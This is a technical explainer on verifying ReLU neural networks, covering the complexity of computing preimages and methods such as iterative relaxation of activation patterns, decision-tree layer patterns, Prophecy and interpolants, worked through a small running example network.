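Coverage depends on the volume of the preimage, and a small change to Sälzer and Lange's network shows that computing this volume is #P-hard too. In the example, the change is to replace the last term with max(0, 0.5 − a − b − c) and use the condition y > 1.4. The preimage then consists of a small tetrahedron at each of the seven satisfying corners of the cube. Each tetrahedron contains the points whose distances from the corner along the three axes add up to less than 0.1, so its volume is 0.1³/6, or 1/6,000. Dividing the volume of the preimage by 1/6,000 gives the number of satisfying assignments. The same construction works for any number of variables and clauses, so an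 efficient way to compute the volume would also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

Computing the volume of a single polytope is also #P-hard if the dimension is unrestricted, even when the polytope is a cube cut by one plane. The standard formula for the volume of the remaining piece has a term for each of the cube's corners in that piece, and a cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of input dimensions, because even a network with no hidden neurons can have such a preimage. Linear programming can still check any linear condition on this preimage in polynomial time.

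In practice, researchers estimate the volume. Marzari and colleagues, in their 2026 work on preimage bounds, draw random points from the domain and multiply the domain's volume by the share of points that have the property. For the running network, sampling 10,000 points would estimate the area of 12/7 with a standard error of about 0.02.

The number of sample points needed for a given absolute error does not grow with the dimension, but a sample can miss a small preimage. The seven tetrahedra fill about 0.12% of their cube, so about 12 of 10,000 points would land in them. With ten variables, the corner regions would fill less than one part in 10¹³ of the cube even if every assignment satisfied the formula, and no practical sample would find them.

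### Minimal patterns and smallest patterns

If an activation pattern implies the property, freeing some of its neurons may give a shorter condition that covers more inputs. Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns, which stop implying the property if any one neuron is freed. Finding one takes at most one check per neuron, though each check can take a lot of computation. The search frees each neuron in turn and fixes it again if the pattern no longer implies the property. One pass is enough because freeing more neurons only enlarges the set of covered inputs, so a neuron that was needed earlier is still needed later.

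A minimal pattern does not always fix the fewest neurons. In the running network, the signature of (1, −1) has v11 and v21 on and v12 and v22 off. Freeing the second layer first leaves "v11 on, v12 off", which is minimal and covers an area of 1. Freeing the first layer first leads to "v21 on", which fixes only one neuron and covers the whole preimage. Unlike the two-neuron pattern, it is not closed.

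A search might have to compare many combinations to be sure of finding the smallest pattern. Even with every neuron's state taken from one known input, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 300. A clever search can rule out many of them at once, but it still has to determine whether there is a pattern of a given size such that all inputs that follow it have the property. This is a harder form of problem than checking a single pattern, because even a correct guess of the pattern would leave a full verification problem to solve.

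### Why few inputs help

The number of conceivable activation patterns depends only on the number of neurons, but the number of realisable ones also depends on the number of inputs. With one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, each neuron switches along a flat boundary (a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3). The n boundaries divide the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

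regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons.

We can derive the formula by adding the boundaries one at a time and summing the new regions. The earlier boundaries cut the nth boundary into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The nth boundary therefore adds at most as many regions as n − 1 boundaries can make in d − 1 dimensions. For a layer of 50 neurons, the maximum is as follows.

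| Inputs | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

With five inputs, a layer of 50 neurons can produce at most one in about 475 million of the conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons. Doubling the layer to 100 neurons multiplies the maximum number of patterns that can occur by about 33, but the number of conceivable patterns by 2⁵⁰. For an image with 784 pixels, a layer of 50 neurons could produce every pattern, so this limit does not narrow the search.

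In a deeper network, each layer can divide every region left by the previous layers in the same way. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to list all full-dimensional regions of a network and solve a linear program in each. With d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons, the running time is n^(L·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the numbers of layers and inputs are fixed, although the exponent can be large. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, with six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, multiplying the maximum number of pieces each layer can divide a region into gives an upper bound of about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. This is far below the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns, but still too many to list.

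A network can have far fewer regions than the maximum. The running network has six, though its two layers could produce up to 4 × 4 = 16. Vincent and Schwager found 166 regions in a random network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, for which the maximum is 56 × 56 = 3,136. These two examples don't show how the number of regions grows in trained networks generally.

Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption called the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better than listing regions. This rules out a running time such as 2ᵈ·n³, in which the number of inputs, d, does not affect the power of n. The hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other.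 They build a network with one hidden layer and k inputs, each of which selects a vertex of one colour. The output increases by 1 for each valid selection and by 1 for each connected pair of selected vertices. With three colours, it reaches 6 if such a group exists and at most 5 otherwise. A verification algorithm that was much faster for small d would therefore find these groups faster than is possible under the hypothesis.

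If depth is unlimited, a single input is enough to make the problem NP-hard. One number can encode many choices in its digits, and successive layers can read them off. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) encodes a 3-SAT assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. The two digits need a gap between them because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from one value to another. The network also has to reject numbers that are not valid codes, so it repeatedly applies a small function that ends at 0 only very close to a valid code.

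With this construction, Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and its complexity is unknown for two or three. A low input dimension therefore guarantees an efficient algorithm only if depth is also limited.

### What solvers handle in practice

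These results describe the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular query may be much easier. A solver that split every ReLU into its two cases would have to solve 2ⁿ subproblems for n neurons. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before Reluplex could handle only very small networks, for example one hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex could handle 300 neurons because many ReLUs never needed splitting.

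The box in which x1 runs from 0.1 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 0 shows how this happens. Interval arithmetic could not prove y1 > y2 there. It does show that v11 is always on, while v12 may be on or off. Splitting on v12 alone is enough:

- if v12 is off, y1 = 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is at least 0.05
- if v12 is on, y1 = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, which is at least 0.03

Since y2 = −y1 in both cases, the property holds throughout the box, and the proof needed two cases instead of 16. In the smaller box with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.4 to 0, interval arithmetic fixes the states of all four neurons, so no split is necessary. The time a query takes depends heavily on how many neurons are undecided in the region and how many of those affect the property. Network size alone doesn't reliably predict this time, since the ACAS Xu networks on which Reluplex timed out were no larger than the others.

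The 2026 verification competition shows how much solvers have improved since then. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, ten of which ran on machines with a graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on the outputs and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. It supports convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and its developers entered it in every benchmark. Besides ACAS Xu, the benchmarks included vggnet16 and vit, named after a 16-layer image classifier and the vision transformer. The time limits for all queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each.

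The size of the networks in a benchmark can be a misleading guide to what is possible for preimages. A tool that enters a benchmark may not solve every query in it, and a typical query about an image classifier covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, where many neurons may have fixed states. A search for input conditions usually covers a much larger domain. In the running example network, interval arithmetic over the whole square leaves all four neurons undecided. The search also has to settle many regions near the boundary of the preimage, each of which may need its own query.

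The form of the condition also matters, because a solver's input language may not be able to express it. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's earlier specification language could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, which would include a condition such as 3·x1 > 7·x2. A new version released in 2026 can express them, and every benchmark in the competition's main track was available in it. This makes it easier to give a standard solver the regions with sloping boundaries that activation patterns produce, but it does not make the queries easier to solve.

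## Generalising from one input by relaxing its activation pattern

To find a minimal pattern, Gopinath and colleagues start from a single input whose output has the property. The region of inputs with the same activation signature is usually small. They enlarge it by removing the requirement that certain neurons stay on or off, and after each change a solver checks whether every input in the region still produces an output with the property.

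### Freeing layers, then single neurons

The algorithm requires a convex output property, such as a predicted class, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the chosen input and record the state of every hidden neuron.
2. Check whether this signature implies the property. If it doesn't, add the property's own inequalities to those of the signature and return the result.
3. Free all neurons in the last hidden layer and check again. If the property still holds, free the layer before it too, and continue towards the input.
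4. When freeing a layer leads to a counterexample, fix that layer's neurons again. This is the critical layer.
5. Free the neurons of the critical layer one at a time, and fix a neuron again only if freeing it leads to a counterexample.

The final pattern fixes every neuron before the critical layer and at least one neuron in it, and leaves all later neurons free. If no layer is critical, the property holds for every input.

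Working backwards from the last layer keeps the pattern closed, so the input condition is always a single list of linear inequalities. However, in a fully connected network, the algorithm never tries freeing a neuron before the critical layer, because every such neuron feeds into that layer and freeing it would break closure. The result is minimal among closed patterns, but a pattern that is not closed may cover more inputs.

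Gopinath and colleagues give n + m as the maximum number of solver calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the widest one. The algorithm needs one call for the signature, at most one for each hidden layer and one for each neuron in the critical layer. The formula includes the first call only if n also counts the input or output layer. For an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the algorithm needs at most 57 calls, whereas freeing all 300 neurons one at a time would take 301. However, freeing more neurons tends to make the calls harder, because it leaves more states undecided.

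### Two runs on the running network

The table shows what happens for the property y1 > y2 when the algorithm starts from (1, −1) and from (1, 0).

| Start | Pattern to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | v11 on, v12 off, v21 on, v22 off | holds |
| | v11 on, v12 off | holds |
| | no neuron fixed | counterexample (−1, 0) |
| | v12 off | counterexample (−1, 0) |
| | v11 on | counterexample (0.5, 0.25) |
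| (1, 0) | v11 on, v12 on, v21 on, v22 off | holds |
| | v11 on, v12 on | counterexample (0.5, 0.25) |
| | v11 on, v12 on, v22 off | counterexample (0.5, 0.25) |
| | v11 on, v12 on, v21 on | holds |

Starting from (1, −1), the algorithm can relax the whole second layer but must keep both first-layer neurons fixed. It returns "v11 on, v12 off", the piece of the preimage with area 1, which gives a coverage of 7/12, or about 0.58.

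From (1, 0), the second layer is already critical, and the algorithm can free only v22. It returns "v11 on, v12 on, v21 on", the piece with area 5/7, which gives a coverage of 5/12, or about 0.42.

Together, the two conditions make up the whole preimage. For a larger network, one could repeat the algorithm, each time from an input that no earlier condition covers, but this may take a very large number of runs.

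Neither run can find the largest possible condition, "v21 on", because that pattern is not closed.

The order in which the algorithm frees neurons within the critical layer can also affect the result. Every order leads to a minimal pattern, but not always to the same one, although Gopinath and colleagues write that the order does not matter because the conditions in a layer are independent. For example, the algorithm can start again from (1, 0) with the property y1 ≥ y2, which includes ties. The second layer is still critical, because (1, 0.75) has both first-layer neurons on and y1 < y2. Within that layer, either "v21 on" or "v22 off" is enough to guarantee the property. Freeing v21 first leaves "v22 off" and an area of 5/6, while freeing v22 first leaves "v21 on" and an area of 5/7. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that a network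 can have several minimal patterns for the same property.

### Layer patterns

If the critical layer is deep in the network, the final pattern fixes all the neurons before that layer, and few inputs may follow the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues observe that a condition built from a full signature may cover only the original input and a few very close to it. They therefore also use layer patterns, which fix neurons in one hidden layer and leave all earlier neurons free.

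The region of a layer pattern is a union of convex regions. We can group the inputs that follow the pattern by the states of all the neurons that feed into the fixed ones. Each group's states form a closed pattern together with the layer pattern, so each group is convex. If k neurons feed into the fixed ones, there are at most 2ᵏ groups, many of which may be empty.

The pattern "v21 on" has two feeding neurons and so four possible groups:

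- v11 on, v12 off: v21 is always on, which gives the piece with area 1
- v11 on, v12 on: v21 is on if x2 < (3/7)·x1, which gives the piece with area 5/7
- v11 off, v12 on: v21 is always off, so the group is empty
- v11 off, v12 off: v21 is always off, so the group is empty

The layer pattern thus recovers both pieces of the preimage and has a coverage of 1. The opposite pattern, "v21 off", covers the rest of the square, a non-convex region.

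A layer pattern only restricts the signs of some of the layer's values, but the set of inputs that satisfy it can be as complicated as the preimage itself. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a layer too close to the output gives uninteresting patterns, because one pattern may include every input with the property. In the running example, v21 is on exactly when y1 > y2, so finding the inputs that turn it on still requires working back through the first layer.

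### Learning layer patterns from data

To find layer patterns, Gopinath and colleagues run the network on many inputs and record which neurons of a chosen layer are on and whether the output has the property. They then train a decision tree to predict the property from these neuron states. Each branch point tests whether one neuron is on, so every path from the root to a leaf is a layer pattern. Training selects tests that separate inputs with the property from those without it well, which tends to produce short patterns that many inputs follow. If the property is a predicted class, a single tree trained to predict the class can supply patterns for all classes.

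They illustrate the method with five inputs and the first hidden layer. The table adds the states of the second.

| Input | v11, v12 | v21, v22 | y1 > y2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on, off | on, off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on, on | on, off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on, off | on, off | yes |
| (0, 1) | off, on | off, on | no |
| (4, 3) | on, on | off, on | no |

A tree for the first layer produces the pattern "v11 on, v12 off", with a support of two. The tree cannot separate (1, 0) from (4, 3), because both have v11 and v12 on. Their leaf is impure (some of its inputs satisfy the property and others do not), so the method discards it.

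In the second layer, a single split on either neuron separates the inputs perfectly. If the tree splits on v22, the resulting pattern is "v22 off". All three inputs in the leaf have the property, but the pattern doesn't imply it, since the tie (−1, 0) also has v22 off. A pure leaf therefore gives only a candidate pattern, which a solver has to check.

If the check fails, the method strengthens the pattern by also fixing every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. In the example, v21 is on for all three, so the pattern becomes "v21 on, v22 off", which the solver can prove. This shrinks the region but keeps all the supporting inputs. If the stronger pattern also fails, the method fixes the entire layer to the states of one supporting input, which may lose many of the others. If this fails too, the method discards the pattern.

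Each candidate therefore needs at most three solver calls. Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding the counterexamples to the data and training a new tree, but this could require many more calls.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known advisories. Learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer, or 4.5 minutes in total. They speak of 25 layer patterns, but their detailed results list 25 combinations of a layer and an advisory, each with between 734 and 3,923 patterns. This makes 44,971 patterns altogether. The largest support of any single pattern varies widely between advisories:

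| Advisory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 32,384 | 51,709 | 26,134 | 25,489 | 109,147 |
| Weak left | 265 | 497 | 210 | 732 | 120 |
| Weak right | 148 | 571 | 134 | 745 | 1,324 |
| Strong left | 311 | 1,262 | 945 | 1,424 | 2,097 |
| Strong right | 437 | 1,410 | 552 | 2,138 | 2,133 |

Patterns at later layers do not always have more support. These numbers also depend on how often each kind of encounter occurs in the data, so they do not measure the volume of a region.

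The pattern with the largest support is at layer 5, for the output "clear of conflict", and covers about 28% of the inputs. (The text gives its support as 109,417, slightly more than the figure in the table.) Reluplex proved it in less than five minutes, but only after two strengthening steps, which left 48 of the layer's 50 neurons constrained. The published support is for the original pattern, so it does not show how many inputs the proved version covers.

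They also derived input conditions from this layer pattern by fixing all the neurons up to layer 5. For 5,532 of the supporting inputs, this gave 3,600 different conditions. Reluplex proved all of them in about a minute each, or about 60 hours if run one after another. Each condition leaves only the 50 neurons of the sixth layer free and covers an average of 1.5 inputs from the data. Together, the conditions account for about 5% of the layer pattern's support. Each one holds for infinitely many inputs, everywhere in its region, but describing a large part of the preimage this way would take very many conditions.

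### Results on MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Gopinath and colleagues first used a small MNIST network with ten hidden layers of ten neurons each, for which iterative relaxation needs at most 21 solver calls. They report finding 22 input conditions this way. The best one guarantees that the network outputs the digit 6 and has a support of 3,904 images. It fixes the activation states of all ten neurons in the first layer and one in the second, so it consists of only 11 linear inequalities on the 784 pixels.

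Half of the 22 conditions, however, have a support of less than 20. The result depends strongly on the starting image. For example, three conditions for the digit 9 have supports of 236, 10 and 1. The last condition fixes all 100 neurons, so relaxation removed no constraints.

The layer patterns generally have more support. For example, a pattern that fixes six neurons in layer 7 covers 5,333 images that the network classifies as 0. Two of the eight published entries are doubtful because they fix neurons in two layers and have supports of 19,962 and 18,735, although the training set contains only about 6,000 images of each digit. Reluplex found counterexamples to some candidate patterns, and these images closely resembled others in a different class.

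An unproved pattern can still be useful if occasional errors are acceptable. Gopinath and colleagues used layer patterns to speed up a larger MNIST network with eight hidden layers. They selected patterns at the first max-pooling layer that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images. When an image followed one of these patterns, the program returned the pattern's class and skipped the remaining layers. This reduced the running time by 22% and the accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

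### Starting from a whole class

A pattern can also be derived from many inputs instead of one. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposed using patterns that most inputs of a class share, and Geng and colleagues developed ways to shorten them. For MNIST, they fix a neuron if at least 99% of a class's training images put it in the same state. Far fewer than 99% of images follow the resulting pattern, because an image must match it at every fixed neuron.

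Geng and colleagues compare three ways of freeing neurons. The slowest frees them one at a time and calls the solver Marabou after each change. A faster method frees random groups of neurons and keeps the change if the pattern still implies the property. The third starts by collecting adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. It keeps fixed any neuron whose state differs from the pattern in at least one example, and frees the others before calling the solver. The results below are for the digit 0 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

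| Method | Neurons fixed | Solver calls | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Freeing random groups gives most of the gain in coverage with less than a twentieth of the solver calls. The resulting patterns need not be closed, so their regions may not be convex. Even the slowest method may not reach a minimal pattern, because it keeps a neuron fixed if Marabou does not finish within five minutes.

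Geng and colleagues estimate that freeing neurons one at a time enlarged the region for the digit 0 by a factor of about 10⁸. They measure this using the volume of a box that extends from a central training image to the edges of the region. In 784 dimensions, lengthening every side of a box by 2.4% increases its volume by this much. The share of test images covered is easier to interpret, but it does not by itself show how far the guarantee extends. Their definition also accepts patterns that guarantee the class only within a small box around a reference image, so an input condition based on such a pattern must also include the box.

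### The Prophecy tool and rules with thresholds

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the decision-tree method into a tool that learns rules, tests them on held-out data and passes them to Marabou. Its rules can express more properties because they can compare a neuron's value with any threshold, not only zero. In the running network, no on/off pattern can describe the preimage of y1 > 0.15, because the preimage's boundary cuts through a region. The rule "v21 > 0.15" describes it exactly.

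The proof covers only some of the inputs that satisfy the rule. Prophecy takes the training inputs that satisfy the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each input coordinate and of each neuron in the layer. Marabou then checks only inputs that stay within these ranges. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's values to those of one training input, and then, if necessary, fixes the input as well. The layer's values determine the output of a feed-forward network, so these last two checks can only confirm an output the network has already computed.

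In an MNIST example, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5, with a support of 4,332, in 15 seconds. The rule is on the last dense layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,800, so it nearly restates the prediction. Marabou did not fully prove a rule for the digit 2 on the preceding layer of 32 neurons. In 20 minutes, it ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

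Other researchers have trained similar trees to recognise features of the input instead of properties of the output. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), a replication study, describes how to extract rules for such features from neuron values. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) assigns the feature "line" to images of the digits 1, 4 and 7. A solver cannot prove such a rule without a formula defining the feature, so the evidence for it comes from labelled data.

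Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 values from one layer for each of 497 images of cars and trucks, and trained a decision tree to predict from these values whether CLIP had classified the image correctly. The main rule for correct classifications was right for every training image it covered, but for only 67% of the test images it covered. The published percentages fit a test set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, in which CLIP was right for 67% of all images, so the rule did no better on the test set than assuming that CLIP was always correct.

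## Proving a looser property first to get a larger region

When the boundary between two classes crosses the region of the starting input's activation signature, the signature does not imply the output property. Iterative relaxation then keeps every neuron fixed and only adds the property's own inequalities. *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora, 2020) proposes a way to relax the signature in this case too.

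### When the class boundary crosses the starting region

This problem never arises in the running network for y1 > y2, because each of the network's six regions lies entirely inside or outside the preimage. It can arise in a network with only two hidden neurons. Let v = ReLU(x1 + 1) and w = ReLU(x2), with outputs y1 = v − 0.1·w − 1 and y2 = 0. When x1 and x2 are both between −1 and 1, v equals x1 + 1, so the margin y1 − y2 is x1 − 0.1·max(0, x2).

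At the input (0.5, −0.5), v is on and w is off. The margin in this region is x1, so the class boundary x1 = 0 runs through the middle of it. The algorithm returns "v on, w off and x1 > 0", which has an area of 1. The preimage has an area of 1.95, because turning w on lowers the margin by at most 0.1. The condition misses nearly half of the preimage because it requires w to be off, even though w barely affects the margin.

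Dingliwal and colleagues use this algorithm as their baseline, and their version matches the pseudocode that Gopinath and colleagues published. The accompanying prose describes starting from the signature combined with the property's inequalities and dropping constraints until the condition is minimal, but the pseudocode drops constraints only if the signature alone implies the property. Otherwise, the algorithm may return a condition that isn't minimal, contrary to the claim that it always returns a minimal one. In the example, one could free v and the remaining condition would still guarantee the property.

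### Deriving the remedy

Inside the starting region, both scores are affine functions of the input, say y1 = w1·x + b1 and y2 = w2·x + b2. The margin there equals

L(x) = (w1 − w2)·x + (b1 − b2)

One can evaluate L at any input, but outside the starting region it may differ from the actual margin. Dingliwal and colleagues choose a positive number ε and replace y1 > y2 with the looser property

y1 − y2 > L(x) − ε

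The actual margin may exceed L(x) by any amount, but must fall short of it by less than ε. The method then has two steps:

1. Relax the signature as before, first by layers and then by single neurons, but check the looser property after each change.
2. Add the inequality L(x) ≥ ε to the relaxed pattern.

The first step can always begin, because the margin y1 − y2 equals L(x) in the starting region, which is greater than L(x) − ε. The final condition guarantees y1 > y2 because any input that satisfies it follows the relaxed pattern, so y1 − y2 > L(x) − ε, and also satisfies L(x) ≥ ε, so L(x) − ε is at least 0. The relaxed pattern is closed, so its region is convex, and adding the linear inequality L(x) ≥ ε keeps it convex.

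In the two-neuron network, L(x) = x1, and the actual margin is never more than 0.1 below L(x). With ε just above 0.1, the method can free both neurons, which leaves only the condition x1 ≥ ε. This region has an area of about 1.8, so coverage rises from 0.51 to 0.92.

Dingliwal and colleagues expect many neurons in trained networks to have as little effect as w. They base this on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone. The hypothesis makes their expectation plausible but doesn't guarantee that a neuron's effect on the margin stays below ε throughout a region, so the solver has to prove this for each pattern.

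### The trade-off on the running network

For the running network, starting from (1, 0) gives L(x) = 0.6·x1 − 1.4·x2. Any positive ε is enough to free the second layer, because the actual margin is never below L(x) while v11 and v12 are both on. If v21 is on, the margin equals L(x). If v22 is on, the margin exceeds L(x) by 0.2·(x1 + x2). In the region of ties, the margin is 0 and L(x) is at most 0. The margin is also at least L(x) in the upper triangle, where only v12 and v22 are on, so the method can free v11 as well.

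Freeing v12 adds the left and lower triangles. At their shared corner (−1, −1), the scores tie but L(x) is 0.8, the largest shortfall in the square, so the method can free all four neurons only if ε is above 0.8. The table compares the results with plain relaxation.

| ε | Neurons fixed | Area | Coverage | Includes (1, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain relaxation | v11 on, v12 on, v21 on | 0.714 | 0.42 | yes |
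| 0.1 | v12 on | 0.645 | 0.38 | yes |
| 0.3 | v12 on | 0.516 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.6 | v12 on | 0.350 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.8 | v12 on | 0.257 | 0.15 | no |
| just above 0.8 | none | 0.857 | 0.50 | no |
| 1 | none | 0.595 | 0.35 | no |

Up to ε = 0.8, the relaxed pattern stays the same and the area is (5/7)·(1 − ε/2)². The area shrinks as ε rises because the boundary L(x) = ε moves further into the region. Just above 0.8, the last neuron becomes free and the area jumps to 6/7, more than plain relaxation achieves. Raising ε further shrinks the area again because no neurons are left to free.

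The largest region does not contain (1, 0), the input where the search started. The margin there is 0.6, which is below ε, so the added inequality excludes it. This doesn't matter if the aim is to describe the class, but the condition can no longer explain the network's decision at (1, 0).

Starting from (1, −1), where L(x) = x1 − x2, the method can produce a larger region than plain relaxation. The actual margin falls short of L(x) by at most 4/7, or about 0.57, so an ε slightly above that frees every neuron. The resulting region, roughly x1 − x2 ≥ 0.57, has an area of about 1.02, compared with 1 for plain relaxation. It includes the starting input, where the margin is 2, well above ε.

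Dingliwal and colleagues set ε by multiplying the margin at the starting input by a fixed factor. This adapts ε to the scale of the network's scores, and a factor of at most 1 keeps the starting input in the region. A factor of 0.5 worked best on average in their tests. In the running network, this factor gives ε = 0.3 from (1, 0) and ε = 1 from (1, −1). The resulting regions have areas of 0.516 and 0.5, compared with 0.714 and 1 from plain relaxation. For these starting inputs, the signature already implies the property, so the added inequality shrinks the region unnecessarily.

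Part of this loss arises because the looser property has to hold for every input that follows the pattern, even those that L(x) ≥ ε later excludes. The solver could instead check directly whether the pattern and the inequality together imply y1 > y2. Starting from (1, 0) with the inequality L(x) > 0, this check lets the search free v12 as long as v11 stays on. The result is "v11 on and 3·x1 > 7·x2", which is the exact preimage. But if the search frees v11 before v12, it ends with "v12 on" and an area of only 5/7.

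The direct check is close to what Gopinath and colleagues describe in their prose, and Dingliwal and colleagues do not test it. ε would still have a use with this check. In the two-neuron network, x1 > 0 is not enough to free w, since the input (0.05, 1) satisfies it and has a margin of −0.05.

### Tests on diabetes records and handwritten digits

Dingliwal and colleagues first illustrate the method on a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of four neurons. With ε = 0.1, the method frees three of the four neurons, while the baseline frees two. The main test uses a network that predicts diabetes from measurements such as glucose level and blood pressure. This network has hidden layers of 12 and 10 neurons and is 81% accurate. The training data produce only 127 of its 2²² (about 4.2 million) conceivable patterns. Dingliwal and colleagues ran both methods from one input for each of these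 127 patterns, with Marabou as the solver.

In 53 of the 127 cases, the signature alone did not imply the predicted class, so the baseline could not relax anything. The problem that motivates the method is therefore common, at least in this network. With a factor of 0.5, the new method found a region with more support in 50 cases and equal support in 41. Its region must have had less support in the other 36 (28%).

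The published counts do not show how many of the 50 improvements fall among the 53 cases in which the baseline was stuck. If most of them do, one could use plain relaxation wherever the first check succeeds and the looser property elsewhere. Running both methods and keeping the better region would also avoid the 36 losses, but it would take more solver calls.

The second measure is the volume of the largest axis-aligned box that fits inside each region. Gopinath and colleagues choose a box by maximising the sum of its side lengths, but Dingliwal and colleagues maximise its volume. They state that their method does better on both measures in most cases. For support at the fixed factor, this is true only if ties count, because 50 of 127 is less than half. They also plot results with the best factor for each input, which naturally look better than those with a fixed factor.

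Average support and average volume both rise and then fall as the factor grows, as expected from the trade-off. However, Dingliwal and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 using the same diabetes data on which they report the comparison, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high. For a fair test, they could choose the factor using some starting inputs and measure the gain on others, or on another network.

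The MNIST experiment used a network with ten hidden layers of ten neurons. It tried only two starting images because the solver calls required a lot of computation. For one image, the support rose from 343 to 397 training images, a gain of 16%. The paper gives no figures for the other. The published derivation covers only two classes, but predicting one of ten digits involves nine margins, each with its own affine function. The paper does not explain how the derivation was extended.

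This short project report tests only one small network in detail. It shows that the method is sound and sometimes finds larger regions, but it has too little evidence to show that the method usually does so, or that the gain justifies the solver calls in larger networks.

### Interpolants in logic

Dingliwal and colleagues compare their looser property to an interpolant, a formula that serves as an intermediate step in a proof. McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, defines it for two formulas A and B that cannot both be true. An interpolant P has three properties:

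- A implies P
- P and B cannot both be true
- P uses only variables that occur in both A and B

To prove that A implies C, we take B to be "not C". The interpolant P then splits the proof into "A implies P" and "P implies C". The third property makes P more than a restatement of A, because P must leave out anything that does not appear in B.

The earlier proof that the lower right quarter of the square belongs to class 1 contains an interpolant. Let A consist of x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 and the definition of the first hidden layer. Let B consist of the definition of the rest of the network and y1 ≤ y2. The two formulas share only the variables v11 and v12. The proof first showed that v11 > 0 and v12 ≤ v11, which together form the interpolant, and then used only these two facts, without the input, to show that y1 > y2.

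The looser property also fits the definition of an interpolant if A contains the relaxed pattern and the whole network, and B states that L(x) ≥ ε and y1 ≤ y2. Both formulas contain the input and the two scores, so the interpolant may use them too. Dingliwal and colleagues choose the looser property in advance and then search for a pattern that implies it, whereas McMillan's method derives the interpolant from a finished proof.

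McMillan used interpolants to verify hardware. A solver can prove that a circuit reaches no faulty state within k steps, but this doesn't rule out a fault at a later step. McMillan's method divides the problem after the first step and computes an interpolant from the solver's proof. The interpolant describes a set that contains every state the circuit can reach in one step, but none from which a fault could follow in the remaining steps. The method repeats this, enlarging the set each time. If the set stops growing, the circuit is proved correct. If it becomes too loose to rule out a fault within k steps, the method starts again with a larger k.

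Computing the interpolant takes time proportional to the size of the proof, although the proof can be exponentially long. McMillan verified 19 of 20 properties of a unit in a commercial microprocessor this way. The standard method at the time could not verify any of them within 30 minutes.

In a neural network, the proof can naturally be divided at a hidden layer. Gopinath and colleagues do this by using layer patterns as interpolants. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) adapts interpolants to statistical inference. The premise is an input, the conclusion is the network's prediction, and the interpolant typically describes activations in a hidden layer.

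### Working backwards with interpolants

Interpolants can also approximate the whole preimage without a starting input. Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, go back through the network one layer at a time, like the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret, but simplify the set at every layer. To find an over-approximation, they first sample inputs that lack the output property and record the values that these inputs produce in each layer. At each layer, starting from the last, they then compute an interpolant between two sets:

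- all values that the layer maps into the over-approximation already found for the next layer
- the recorded values of the sampled inputs

These sets cannot overlap, because the over-approximation for the next layer already excludes the samples. The interpolant contains all of the first set and none of the second, and becomes the over-approximation for the next step back. At the input, the result provably contains the preimage and excludes every sampled point. Applying the same procedure to the opposite property and taking everything outside the result gives an under-approximation.

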